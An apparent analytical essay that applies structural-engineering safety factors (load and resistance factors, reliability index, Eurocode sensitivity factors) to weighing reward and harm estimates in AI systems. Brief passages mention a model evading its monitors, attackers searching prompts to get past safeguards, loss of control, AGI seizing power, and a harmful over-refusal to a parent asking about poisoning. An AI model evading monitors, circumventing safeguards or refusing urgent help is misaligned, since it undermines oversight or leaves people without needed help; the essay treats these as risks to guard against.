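# Dividing Safety Margins Between Task Goals and Harm Limits in Learned Systems

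## How structural codes divide a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance a designer keeps between a system's expected state and the state in which it fails. Building codes in North America, Europe and elsewhere divide that margin into parts. One factor raises the load an engineer must assume, and another lowers the strength the engineer may count on. The factors differ in size because engineers know some quantities better than others. People who train and test AI systems face a related choice. They want a system to do its task well and keep harm below some limit, but they can only estimate how far it does either, so they must decide how much to distrust each estimate.

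A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules somebody wrote. Its *task objective* is what its developers train or judge it to do well, and they usually measure success with a number called the *reward*. Its *harm constraint* is a limit on harm that it must respect however well it does the task, and the number that measures the harm is called the *cost*. The *policy* is the rule by which the system picks an action or a reply in each situation, and training changes this rule. The developer tries to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below the limit.

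For example, when a chatbot answers questions about medicines, a clear and correct answer earns a high reward, and one that could lead someone to a dangerous dose carries a high cost. Pharmacists can't grade millions of answers, so the developers collect a limited number of human judgements and fit two further models to them. The *reward model* predicts how highly a judge would rate an answer, and the *cost model* predicts how harmful the judge would find it. Both models can be wrong, so a chatbot may exceed the harm limit even when its predicted cost is within it, and its answers may be mediocre even when their predicted reward is high.

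A developer can guard against such errors with *pessimism*, which means acting on a value that is worse than the best estimate by a stated amount. The worse value is lower for reward and higher for cost. *Unequal pessimism* means using different amounts for the two. For about four decades, structural engineers have chosen such amounts with an explicit mathematical method.

### One factor for every uncertainty

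*Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how engineers generally used a single number as the safety margin until the 1960s. They computed the stress in a member (the force per unit of area), assuming that the member behaved elastically, and kept it below a set fraction of the yield stress, at which the material begins to deform permanently. If the limit is 60% of the yield stress, a member at that limit could bear 1/0.6 times the computed stress before yielding, so the *factor of safety* is 5/3, or about 1.67. This one factor had to cover heavier loads than expected, weaker steel and errors in the calculation. Nobody knew what risk of failure it implied. The writers of the standard set it by a value judgment based on experience, and it generally fell over the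 twentieth century.

The fraction varied with the material. *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion*, a 1980 report by the US National Bureau of Standards, lists limits of 0.225 to 0.45 of the crushing strength for concrete in the American code of 1951, 0.66 of the yield strength for certain steel sections in bending, and 0.2 to 0.25 of the strength of small clear specimens for timber. These fractions reflected the profession's sense of how variable each material was. But the old method applied the whole margin to the material's strength and added none to the loads, such as the weight of the roof and the snow on it.

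Using a single number was simple, and engineers knew how to do it. It worked well as long as construction changed slowly and each generation could learn from the last one's failures. But the Bureau's report identifies two faults, both of which come from making one number cover everything.

Two roofs designed for the same snow and the same allowable stresses can have different probabilities of failure. A heavy reinforced concrete slab is less likely to fail than a light folded plate because most of its load is its own weight, which an engineer can calculate closely from the drawings, while snow depends on the weather. As an invented example, suppose each roof's total load is scaled to 100 and the factor of safety is 5/3, so each roof fails at about 167. Snow has to reach more than four times its assumed value to cause failure if it makes up 20 of the 100, but only about 1.8 times if it makes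 up 80.

The other fault appears when one load counteracts another. The Bureau gives the example of a tall structure whose weight compresses its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls the windward side apart with a stress of 500. The net pull is 100 and the material can take 200, so the nominal factor of safety is two. If the wind load rises by a fifth, its pull becomes 600 and the net pull becomes 200, which puts the structure at its limit. The factor of safety against the wind, the only load likely to vary, was therefore 1.2. The Bureau's report connects the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England with this mechanism.

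Disasters added to the pressure for change. According to NIST, investigators found deficiencies in the safety provisions of existing codes after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, the 1978 collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof under snow and freezing rain, and several hurricanes and cyclones. Meanwhile, the theory of structural reliability had matured enough to offer an alternative.

### Separate factors for load and strength

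The new method starts from a list of ways to fail. A structure or a part of it reaches a *limit state*, in the Bureau's definition, when it becomes unfit for its intended purpose. Collapse is one limit state, and a floor that sags until the doors jam is another, for which codes tolerate a higher probability. For each limit state the engineer checks an inequality:

γ₁Q₁ + γ₂Q₂ + … ≤ φRₙ

Each Q is a nominal load effect, the force or bending moment that one type of load produces in the member at the value printed in the code. Dead load (the weight of the building), live load (people and furniture), wind and snow each have their own Q. Each Q is multiplied by a *load factor*, γ, which is usually greater than one. Rₙ is the nominal resistance, the strength the engineer calculates from specified dimensions and material properties. It is multiplied by the *resistance factor*, φ, which is less than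 one. American engineers call this scheme load and resistance factor design.

Load and resistance factors cover more than their names suggest. In *An Introduction to Load and Resistance Factor Design for Steel Buildings* (1978), Pinkham and Hansell explain that a load factor allows for changes in a load over time, uncertainty about where on the structure it will act, and simplifications such as treating scattered furniture as a uniform layer. The resistance factor allows for variable steel and for members made slightly thin or crooked. It also allows for differences between the design formula and test results, so it covers error in a predictive model as well as variation in a material. Their version of the inequality had a further factor of 1.1 for errors in the structural analysis, since real joints are neither perfectly rigid nor perfectly free. The American load standard that followed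 dropped this factor, and its drafters included that uncertainty in the load statistics.

*Load and Resistance Factor Design* (Galambos, 1981) gives the rule 1.2D + 1.6L ≤ 0.85Rₙ for a steel beam with dead load D, live load L and nominal strength Rₙ. Dead load gets the smaller factor because engineers can predict it better. For a column, the 0.85 drops to 0.75 because the theory of columns is less accurate than the theory of beams. Snow takes the same factor as live load, so a heavy roof with 80 units of dead load and 20 of snow needs a nominal strength of about 151. A light roof with the proportions reversed needs about 179. The overall safety factor, which used to be the same for both roofs, is now 1.5 for the heavy one and 1.8 for the light one, without an engineer having to make a special judgement about either.

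When dead load counteracts the wind by holding a structure down, the pessimistic assumption is that there will be less of it, so the American rules multiply it by 0.9, while multiplying the wind load by 1.3. In the Bureau's example, the dead load becomes 360 and the wind load 650. The net pull is 290 against a strength of 200, so a design that satisfied the old rule fails the new one even before the resistance factor is applied.

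The rules do not assume that every load peaks at once, because a building will hardly ever hold its heaviest crowd during its strongest wind. The Bureau instead assumed that the largest combined effect occurs when one load is at its lifetime maximum and the others are at whatever value they happen to have. In the combination where wind is at its maximum, live load is counted at half its nominal value.

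How pessimistic a rule is depends on both the factor and the nominal value it is applied to, which may already be pessimistic. Köhler (2020), in *Calibration*, a set of lecture notes on how code-writers choose factors, gives the usual European conventions. The nominal strength of a material is a value that only 5% of samples fall below, and the nominal value of wind or snow is one that the yearly maximum exceeds with a probability of 2%. One of Köhler's examples uses a material with a mean strength of 200 and a standard deviation of 20. Its nominal strength is 167, and a factor of 1.18 lowers the design value to about 142, so more than half of the total reduction comes from the choice of nominal value.

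Galambos also measured how uneven the older practice had been, using the *reliability index*, written β, which rises as failure becomes less likely. One extra unit corresponds very roughly to a tenfold fall in the probability of exceeding the limit state. For a steel beam running over two spans, the allowable-stress rules led to a section weighing 62 pounds per foot with a β of 5.6, and the new factors led to one weighing 50 pounds per foot with a β of 3.5. The whole saving cannot be credited to dividing the factor, because another part of the 1978 steel specification led to the same lighter section by applying a single load factor of 1.7 to everything and calculating the beam's plastic strength. Two procedures in the same specification could therefore differ by two units of β for the same beam, and nobody could have seen this from the factors of safety.

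### How the margin splits

To choose the factors, code-writers need a rule for how much of the margin belongs to each side. The simplest case has two quantities, a load effect S and a resistance R in the same units. Suppose that they are independent of each other and that each follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with means μS and μR and standard deviations σS and σR. The structure survives as long as R − S is positive. The mean of that difference is μR − μS. Its variance, the square of its standard deviation, is σR² + σS², because the variances of independent quantities add up even when one subtracts the quantities themselves. The reliability index is the mean margin divided by its standard deviation:

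β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average outcome and failure. For normal variables, a β of 3 means a failure probability of about one in 740, and a β of 3.8, the usual European target for collapse over fifty years, means about one in 14,000.

Now turn the formula round. Let a code demand some value of β, and write σM for the square root in the denominator. The distance between the means must then be at least β times σM. Since σM equals (σR² + σS²)/σM, that distance falls into two pieces, βσR²/σM and βσS²/σM. Moving the resistance piece to the other side gives

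μR − αRβσR ≥ μS + αSβσS

where αR stands for σR/σM and αS for σS/σM. On the left is a strength lower than the mean, on the right a load higher than the mean, and these are the *design values*. The two α are the *sensitivity factors*. Their squares add up to one, and each square is both that side's share of the total variance and its share of the margin.

Suppose, for example, that the load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the strength has a mean of 175 and a standard deviation of 15. The combined standard deviation is √(400 + 225) = 25, the mean margin is 75, and β is 3. The sensitivity factors are 20/25 = 0.8 for the load and 15/25 = 0.6 for the strength. The design load is 100 + 0.8 × 3 × 20 = 148, and the design strength is 175 − 0.6 × 3 × 15 = 148. These are equal because the design only just satisfies the requirement. Relative to the means, the load factor is 1.48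 and the resistance factor is 148/175, or about 0.85. The load accounts for 48 of the 75 units of margin and the strength for 27.

Swapping the standard deviations, so that the load has 15 and the strength 20, leaves the means, the total margin and β unchanged but moves both design values to 127. The load factor drops to 1.27 and the resistance factor to 0.73, and the strength now takes 48 units of the margin. Each side's share is proportional to the square of its standard deviation, so a ratio of 4 to 3 in standard deviation becomes 16 to 9 in margin. With standard deviations of 24 and 7, which also combine to 25, the more uncertain side would take 92% of the margin.

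When load and strength are each measured in standard deviations from their own means, the *design point* is the point nearest the origin on the line where load equals strength. For normal variables, it is the most likely point of failure. In the example, it is the point where both equal 148. The load there is 2.4 standard deviations above its mean and the strength is 1.8 below, so by Pythagoras the distance from the origin is √(5.76 + 3.24) = 3, which is β.

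This also explains why neither side gets the full three standard deviations. An engineer who designed for a load of 160 and a strength three standard deviations below its mean would need a mean strength of 205. That design has a β of 4.2 and fails about a hundredth as often as the code allows. An extreme load together with an equally extreme weakness is much rarer than either alone, so a margin that fully covers both uses more material than the code requires.

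These results assume that load and strength are independent. If heavy loads tended to coincide with weak members, the variance of the margin would grow, and a correlation of −0.5 between load and strength would cut β in the example from 3 to about 2.5 and make failure five times as likely. The assumption of normal distributions matters less, because reliability analysts can replace each distribution with a normal one that matches it at the design point, find the new design point, and repeat until the answer stops changing. The Bureau's report shows that working from the means instead makes β depend on how the failure condition is written. For one steel beam, β is 3.97 if the condition is an equation about strength and 4.28 if it is an equation about stress. The calculation at the design point, which also allows for the skewed distribution of yield stress, gives 5.14 for both.

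### Why EN 1990 fixes the sensitivity factors

Köhler warns that the inequality only appears to separate strength from load, since αS contains the standard deviation of the strength and αR that of the load. In Köhler's example of a rod in tension, the engineer needs the rod's thickness to find the design load, but the calculation was supposed to determine that thickness. *Potential and Challenges of the Design Value Approach* (Köhler and Sørensen, 2021) states that the sensitivity factors always depend on the complete reliability problem.

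That is awkward for the people who write codes, because they divide the work. One committee specifies loads and others specify steel, concrete or timber. The Bureau wanted a single set of load factors for every material, because one building may combine concrete slabs, a steel frame and aluminium cladding, and different wind factors for each would cause confusion in the design office. So the load committee must settle its share of the margin without knowing how uncertain the strength will be. In the American steel proposals of 1978, as Pinkham and Hansell explain, the drafters got round this by replacing the square root of summed squares with a plain sum multiplied by a constant. They used 0.55 for every term. (For a number n of equally uncertain terms the exact constant is 1/√n, so 0.55 suits a sum of three or four.)

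European code-writers fixed the sensitivity factors in EN 1990, the standard that sets the basis of design for all the Eurocodes. BSI's *Eurocode* (2002) is the United Kingdom edition. The standard allows a factor of 0.7 for the load effect and 0.8 for the resistance when the standard deviation of the load effect is between 0.16 and 7.6 times that of the resistance. Outside that range, the side with the larger standard deviation takes 1.0 and the other takes 0.4. EN 1990 gives the load factor a minus sign, while some texts put the minus on the resistance factor by a different convention.

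The fixed factors 0.7 and 0.8 cannot be shares in the strict sense, because their squares add up to 1.13 and the squares of true sensitivity factors add up to one. The excess is deliberate. Köhler explains it geometrically, treating the true pair of factors as an arrow of length one whose direction depends on the case, and the fixed pair as an arrow of length 1.06 pointing near the middle of the range. The extra length lets the design meet its target even when the two directions differ somewhat. For a target β of 3.8, the design reaches 4.04 when the directions coincide, and the surplus falls to zero when they are 19.8 degrees apart. For normal variables, that angle covers standard deviations of the load between about 0.4 and 1.8 times that of the strength. Köhler quotes slightly wider limits than the angle supports.

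The table below applies the fixed values to the worked example, with a mean load of 100 and a target β of 3. In each row, the exact method would require a mean strength of 175.

| Standard deviation of load | Standard deviation of strength | Exact design value | Load's true share of the margin | Mean strength under fixed factors | β that results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 148 | 64% | 178 | 3.12 |
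| 15 | 20 | 127 | 36% | 179.5 | 3.18 |
| 24 | 7 | 169 | 92% | 167 | 2.69 |
| 7 | 24 | 106 | 8% | 172 | 2.89 |

When the two sides are about equally uncertain, the simplification uses slightly more material than necessary. When one side is much more uncertain, it makes the structure less safe, and EN 1990 permits its use far beyond the range in which it meets the target. With a target of 3.8 and normal variables, β falls to about 3.4 at the lower end of the permitted range and to about 3.0 at the upper end, where failure is some seventeen times as likely as the target allows. Just outside the permitted range, the values of 1.0 and 0.4 apply instead, and β rises to about 4. A structure whose load is 7.5 times as uncertain as its strength is therefore less reliable than one whose load is 7.7 times as uncertain.

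The values have nonetheless lasted. Köhler traces them to 1981 work by König and others and reports that the 2020 draft of the revised EN 1990 kept both. Feiri, Lux and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors for the Design of Steel-Reinforced Concrete*, show that the 2023 Eurocode for concrete still uses 0.8 for resistance with a target of 3.8. The first-generation documents remain usable for now, and BSI's *Eurocode* (2026), the amended second-generation text, gives 30 March 2028 as the date the United Kingdom withdraws them.

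Besides fixing sensitivity factors, a code trades accuracy for ease of use by applying the same safety factors to many designs. Köhler's notes illustrate the effect with a beam that carries its own spread-out weight and a single variable load at mid-span. For a span of six metres, a resistance factor of 1.05 with load factors of 1.34 and 1.44 gives the same beam as a resistance factor of 1.18 with load factors of 1.10 and 1.31. A single overall factor of 2.51 on the mean values also gives that beam. For one design, then, any split that gives the right total margin will do. The split matters when the factors must also serve other designs. In a longer beam, more of the bending comes from the beam's own weight, which varies less than the other load, so β changes with the span. Adjusting the single factor only moves the whole curve of β up or down, while adjusting three factors can also flatten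 it and bring every span closer to the target.

Reliability still varies widely across a whole code. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, computed β for 810 design situations, covering nine combinations of material and failure mode under permanent, wind, snow and occupancy loads. Under the simplest load rule that countries may choose, the weighted average was 3.74, close to the target of 3.8, but individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.46. The calculated failure probabilities at the ends of that range differ by a factor of more than two thousand.

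The main cause in that study is the load factor of 1.5, which the rule applies to every variable load even though some are much more uncertain than others. Köhler and colleagues let the factors differ and looked for the set that kept β closest to the target. The resulting factors were 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for occupancy, while the factor for permanent load fell from 1.35 to 1.19. The standard deviation of β dropped to 0.24, and most of the remaining variation came from differences between materials, whose factors they did not change. Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora (2019), in *Calibrating Partial Factors*, studied steel members under Central European conditions and likewise concluded that occupancy, wind and snow need different factors. They also found that the recommended factors provide less reliability than EN 1990 indicates.

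Neither result means that buildings are failing. Köhler and colleagues note that engineers have used the first-generation rules for roughly twenty years without any report of higher failure rates in the countries that chose the less conservative options. Engineers call the calculated probabilities notional. According to BSI's text of EN 1990, they need not match real failure rates, which depend heavily on human error, and the factors do not cover human error. The text also says that most of its factors came from long building tradition, with statistics in a supporting role. The algebra of the design point gives a reason for the form of the rules and a way to test them, but most of the numbers did not come from it.

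## Which distinction in the codes fits task and harm

The distinction between load and resistance in these rules doesn't fit the task objective and harm constraint of an AI system, even though the task objective drives the system on and the harm constraint holds it back. Load and resistance belong to a single requirement, and only the difference between them counts, so an engineer can fix a failing beam with either stronger steel or a lighter roof. The task objective and the harm constraint are separate requirements, and an answer may meet both, only one, or neither. A developer therefore can't make a dangerous answer about a medicine acceptable by writing it more clearly.

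The mistake would also put the margin in the wrong place. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 20 for the load and 15 for the strength, the strength's share was 27 of the 75 units of margin. If the load's standard deviation rises to 36, the total margin for the same β grows to 117, but the strength's share shrinks to about 17. This is correct for a beam, because the larger total covers a shortfall on either side. For a chatbot, with reward as the load and harm as the resistance, the same algebra would allow the system to operate closer to the harm limit when the reward model is less reliable.

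Two other distinctions fit better. Codes set different reliability targets for everyday function and for collapse, and a developer might likewise set different targets for task and harm. Codes also separate load from resistance, which corresponds, within the harm constraint, to separating what a model could do from how well protections would stop it.

Nobody seems to have published separate load and resistance factors for AI, so this mapping is original analysis and untested in practice. Earlier papers borrowed the single margin that covers both. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) proposes limiting the worst ratio or difference between a model's expected loss and that of the best model for the true conditions. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) starts from the example of a bridge designer who divides the strength of steel by 3, and similarly gives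 a physical agent a five-metre safety zone. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards for General-Purpose AI Systems* (2024) recommends a margin between the current model and a plausible version with dangerous capabilities, and suggests more frequent inspections where a large margin is impractical.

### Everyday function and collapse

A structure reaches a *serviceability limit state* when it stops serving its everyday purpose, for instance because a floor sags or a wall cracks, and an *ultimate limit state* when it collapses or tips over. For ordinary buildings over fifty years, BSI's 2002 text of EN 1990 gives a target β of 3.8 for ultimate limit states and 1.5 for serviceability limit states that leave lasting damage. Under the normal distribution, these targets correspond to failure probabilities of about one in 14,000 and one in 15, so the tolerated chance of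 lasting damage, such as a cracked partition, is about nine hundred times that of a collapse.

The standard also lists yearly targets of 4.7 and 2.9, with a formula that converts them to fifty-year values by raising the yearly chance of survival to the fiftieth power. The formula converts 4.7 to 3.8, which matches the fifty-year target. It converts 2.9 to about 1.35, a failure probability of 8.9%, which falls short of the fifty-year target of 1.5. Reaching 1.5 would require a yearly value of about 3.0.

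Other documents differ by far more than this rounding. *Target Reliability*, a chapter of the model code by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, gives yearly serviceability targets of 1.3 to 2.3. Way, Bakker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Serviceability limit state target reliability for concrete structures* that the lowest of these is 1.6 below the European 2.9, which makes the yearly failure probability about fifty times higher. Their own analysis of repair costs gave values between 2.5 and 3.3, which supports the European figure.

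Engineers apply the two targets by assuming different loads for the same structure. For serviceability checks, EN 1990 generally sets every load and material factor to 1.0. Suppose an office floor weighs 40 units and its nominal live load is 60. The check against collapse uses 1.35 × 40 + 1.5 × 60 = 144 units. The check against lasting damage uses 40 + 60 = 100. For a deflection that disappears when people leave the room, the engineer counts only half the live load, which gives 40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70. The engineer has the same information about the floor in all three checks but makes more pessimistic assumptions when the failure would be more serious.

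The standard also divides the authority to set limits. According to Formichi's slides on the revised standard, *EN 1990 'Eurocode'* (2025), the designer agrees serviceability criteria with the client for each project, while national authorities decide the target reliability. A company that buys a chatbot could likewise choose how polished the answers should be, but it has less right to decide the risk to people outside the contract.

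Serviceability matches the task objective only loosely in some places. A floor only has to be stiff enough, whereas developers usually train a system to get as much reward as possible. To follow the codes strictly, they would have to set a minimum standard for the task. Sorting cases by their consequences also works better than sorting them by the labels "task" and "harm". By JCSS's definition, serviceability failures never involve loss of life or limb. A chatbot that overlooks the symptoms of a stroke has failed at its task, but the consequences fit the codes' ultimate category. A tasteless joke may break a harm rule with trivial consequences. For fatigue, an intermediate case in which cracks grow under repeated loading, the code's targets run from 1.5 to 3.8 depending on how easily people can inspect and repair the damage.

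A target also needs a unit of exposure. For a building, the unit is one structural member over fifty years. If a chatbot gave a million answers a day and 0.007% of them were seriously harmful, it would give about 70 seriously harmful answers a day.

Codes can demand less reliability where engineers know less. A larger standard deviation calls for a larger margin to reach a given β, but JCSS recommends lowering the target β when the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) exceeds 40%, because high reliability then costs too much. Taken alone, that rule would justify weak limits on the harms that developers understand least. For extreme consequences, however, JCSS also calls for a full cost-benefit analysis and allows that the right conclusion may be not to build at all.

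### Hazard side and safeguard side

Within the harm constraint, the *hazard side* is how much harm a model could do without protections, and the *safeguard side* is how well protections such as refusals, filters and account bans would prevent that harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses such a pair. Its capability threshold marks the level at which access to a model would greatly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, and its threat analysis also informs how robust the protections must be.

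*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the engineering method. Its hypothetical developer first estimates the risk from an assistant that answers every request, then estimates how far the safeguards reduce it from the time paid testers need to get around them. The argument relies on tests that understate the safeguards' effectiveness, which resembles a lowered strength. It also relies on an upper bound for the risk that would emerge over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly stopped working, which resembles a raised load. Both adjustments are conservative judgements, and there is no target β from which to derive their sizes.

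Hazard and safeguards usually multiply, while load and strength subtract, but logarithms remove that difference. If a model would cause an expected harm H per year without protections, and a fraction q of it gets past them, the requirement is Hq ≤ T for some limit T. This is the same as

log H ≤ log T + log(1/q)

with the hazard on the load side and the safeguards adding to the strength. As an invented example, suppose that one standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of 2.5 for H and a factor of 2 for q. In powers of ten these are about 0.4 and 0.3, which combine to 0.5. A target β of 3 then needs a margin of 1.5 powers of ten, so the best estimate of Hq must be about a thirtieth of the limit. The sensitivity factors of 0.8 and 0.6 divide this into a multiplier of about 9 on the hazard and 3.5 on the fraction that gets through.

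The calculation assumes that errors on the two sides are independent. They may not be, because a model more capable than its developers think could both do more harm and evade its monitors better. In that case β would be lower, as it is when heavy loads coincide with weak members.

Similar pairs of load and resistance appear elsewhere in AI research, but without the factors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap as the difference between AI capability and the human capacity to control it. It also notes that scoring properties such as capability from 0 to 1 would not give them the shared empirical scale that subtraction needs. The task objective can have a load and a resistance of its own. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, rules for replacing words in a meaningless text. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting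 95% of the replacements right. The number of rules is the load and the model's capacity is the resistance, and neither involves harm.

### A refusal that does harm

Some loads help hold a structure up, and multiplying them by a factor above 1 would overstate that help. EN 1990 therefore multiplies permanent loads in ordinary strength checks by 1.35 when they are unfavourable and by 1.0 when they are favourable. A favourable variable load counts as zero, since it may be absent when it would help.

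Formichi analyses a beam that rests on two supports and extends beyond the second. The weight between the supports holds the beam down on the first support, while the weight of the overhang and any load on it tend to lift the beam off. Under the old factors of 0.9 for the helpful weight and 1.1 for the harmful weight, the beam needs an anchor once the variable load exceeds 0.47 of the beam's own weight per metre. The revised standard uses 1.15 and 1.35, which raises the limit to 0.63. Formichi admits that increasing a helpful load looks odd, but its factor is still smaller than the harmful load's. Applying 1.35 to the whole beam would raise the limit to 0.9, because most of the added pessimism would cancel out.

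A chatbot's refusals are like the helpful loads in the codes because they usually reduce harm, but they can also cause it. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed some tablets, and the model refuses because the question concerns a dangerous dose. If the expected harm is 2 on some scale for answering and 3 for refusing, answering is better. A developer who doubles only the figure for answering, out of caution, gets 4 against 3, and the model refuses. A developer may also be inclined to score every refusal as zero harm, in which case the model refuses even without the doubling.

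As a remedy, the codes suggest estimating the harm of a refusal, raising that estimate too, and giving the refusal less credit for the misuse it might prevent. Both options may then exceed the harm limit. In Formichi's example, the engineer adds an anchor. A chatbot could similarly have another option, such as giving a poison control number along with first steps that are safe in any case.

### One error with two effects

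An answer that states the wrong dose fails the task and does harm through the same mistake. The two requirements can still be separate. Weak concrete can make a floor both sag and collapse, and engineers check those two limit states separately. But they can't calculate the probability of both failures by multiplying the two probabilities, because the failures aren't independent. If 5% of answers fail the task, 0.1% are harmful, and every harmful answer is also a task failure, then 0.1% of answers are both. Multiplying would give 0.005%.

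*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) separates hazards that come from a system's competence from those that come from its incompetence. Better task performance reduces harms from incompetence, such as the wrong dose, but worsens harms from competence, such as skilled help with a poisoning. A developer who assumes that task goals and harm limits always conflict will therefore misjudge the harms that come from mistakes.

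EN 1990 also has a *single-source principle*, which lets an engineer apply one factor to loads that share a cause and vary together, such as all the weight of one structure. Formichi compares this with using separate factors. The results differ by 6% in one beam, but in another, where the opposing effects nearly balance, separate factors give a bending moment 68% larger. The principle does not apply to checks of whether a structure will tip over or lift. For AI, this suggests caution about applying a single adjustment to both reward and cost, even when the same judges' mistakes affect both, because the adjustment may cancel out where benefit and harm are most closely balanced.

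### Harm without an agreed measure

The inequality requires hazard, safeguards and limit to be in compatible units. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to supply such units for the thresholds that AI companies publish. They multiplied the number of attacks per year by the chance of success and the harm per success. For cyberattacks this gave a dollar figure, but the estimate of present damage they used runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and they chose many of the other inputs themselves for illustration. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too limited to support a threshold. They also found that Google DeepMind defined its cyber threshold by added harm and OpenAI by what a model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

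Agreement is even harder to reach on *loss of control*, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that even where experts agree that a capability matters, they do not agree on which narrower abilities make it up. A factor of 1.5 on such a capability would have no definite meaning.

Codes address some dangers without a safety factor. To guard against gross human error, for example, EN 1990 recommends that an organisation other than the designer check the calculations for structures whose failure would have the gravest consequences. For a harm that nobody can measure, an outside review or a flat prohibition fits better than a safety factor.

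### Where the analogy breaks

Wind loads a structure regardless of where its weakest bolt is, but people who want to misuse a model look for its weak points, and training can also steer a system towards errors in its cost model. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a safeguard, an ordinary user may never come across one. Someone who tries 10,000 independent prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one. A failure rate measured on typical use is therefore a poor guide to resistance to attack, which is why Clymer and colleagues have their hypothetical developer pay people to attack the safeguards.

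Software also fails differently from steel. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that engineers judge hardware components by their measured random failures, but for software they apply more rigorous development methods as the required level of safety rises. A flaw in a program reappears whenever the same conditions recur, so treating it as a random variation in strength can mislead.

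Building codes also draw on a long record of failures. When calibration produced much larger wind and snow factors, the Eurocodes' background report, quoted by Formichi, urged caution about adopting them, partly because the track record showed no urgent need. Developers of a new kind of AI system have no such record to check their estimates against. NIST's history treats rapid change as a reason to rely on calculated probabilities, since learning from failures may be too damaging. But the calculations need data too. Nadolski and colleagues note that even in construction, test data are often too scarce to predict very rare failures, so analysts choose distributions on theoretical grounds or by convention.

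Finally, an engineer knows before construction which limit states to check. For AI, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a risk model that covers every scenario is extremely difficult to build, and developers should start with a limited number of scenarios. A margin protects against error only in quantities that someone has thought to limit, so it does not cover a limit state missing from the list.

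### Byrnes on high-reliability engineering

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who worked at an engineering firm before turning to AI safety, focuses on this problem in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* He was responding to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called it a serious mistake to reject the safety practices of other fields and asked for long, detailed specifications of acceptable behaviour. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that could, for example, found and run an innovative company by itself.

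Byrnes writes that engineers who build things that must work the first time know exactly what the product should do and in what conditions. A bridge designer, for example, knows how far a bridge may sway under a given load. These engineers have models that relate the tolerances of the parts to the performance of the whole, and they use tests to check those models as well as to pass or fail the product. Byrnes sees no way to write such a specification for an AI whose value lies in doing things that nobody has thought of. In 1994, for example, nobody could have told the founder of Amazon how to run a cloud computing business.

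Yet Byrnes also thinks AGI will need this kind of engineering, because developers will get no second attempt if the first systems with a real opportunity to seize lasting power behave badly. The specification would presumably cover an AI's motives more than its individual actions, and Byrnes does not know how to write or test it.

Byrnes considers the objection that developers need only specify what an AI must not do, roughly as a harm constraint does. Byrnes replies that a capable system will find loopholes in literal rules. If the rules instead appeal to the spirit of the law, making an AI obey three hundred pages of them is no easier or harder than making it obey the single rule "Don't do bad things." This reply is a serious objection to relying on margins alone, because staying further from a badly drawn limit does not correct the limit. It has less force for a narrow harm that people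 can define and test, such as a wrong dose.

Several commenters defended more modest uses. One pointed out that AI companies already write long specifications for their chatbots and extend them as the models improve. Another proposed aiming for 99.99% success on a narrow task, such as resisting certain attacks. Byrnes compared this with certifying a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain, where the failure rate measured on the track no longer applies. The same objection applies to any β calculated from test data, and a larger factor answers it only if somebody can estimate how much the change in conditions matters. *What if we approach AI safety like a technical engineering safety problem*, a 2022 blog post, raises a similar doubt. It recommends engineering methods such as hazard studies and layered barriers, but suggests that these may suit predictable AI tools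 better than powerful agents.

Other replies looked for parts of the problem that engineers can specify. One recommended the methods of the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, which start from the outcomes to avoid and the system states that could lead to them. Another suggested concentrating on physical properties, for example with a switch that cuts the power to a data centre whatever the AI inside is doing. A commenter with experience of large computer systems argued that AGI would run as many copies, so engineers could build a reliable whole from unreliable parts. Two independent checkers that each miss one dangerous act in a thousand would together miss one in a million. But copies of one model share the same training, so they are likely to miss many of the same things.

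## The argument for unequal pessimism

Even for a harm that people can define and test, such as a wrong dose, a developer needs a reason to be more pessimistic about the harm than about the quality of the answers. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Underestimating harm costs more than underestimating task performance.
2. Estimates of rare harm are less certain than estimates of task quality.
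3. A common margin therefore protects too little against harm or wastes task performance.
4. Developers can adjust the two margins separately.

If all four hold, pessimism should be unequal. The first two hold for only some harms, so a developer has to check them for each use of a system.

### What each error costs

The first premise compares harm with task performance, but to choose a margin for harm, a developer needs to know how much worse it is to underestimate the harm than to overestimate it by the same amount. Forecasters have an exact rule for making this choice.

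Suppose the developer acts as though the harm were x. Each unit by which the true harm exceeds x costs a, and each unit by which it falls short of x costs b. Write F(x) for the probability that the true harm is no greater than x. Raising x by one small unit saves a if the true harm is higher, which has probability 1 − F(x), and costs b otherwise. The developer should keep raising x until the two balance:

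a(1 − F(x)) = bF(x), which gives F(x) = a/(a + b)

The best value to act on is therefore a *quantile*, a value that the true harm stays below with a stated probability. Bruzda (2016) mentions its use in the newsvendor problem, where a seller must order newspapers before knowing the demand. If each missed sale costs three dollars and each unsold newspaper costs one, the right order is the 75th percentile of demand. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) shows that quantiles are the best forecasts for a family of such losses. When the loss grows with the square of the error, the best forecast is instead the mean.

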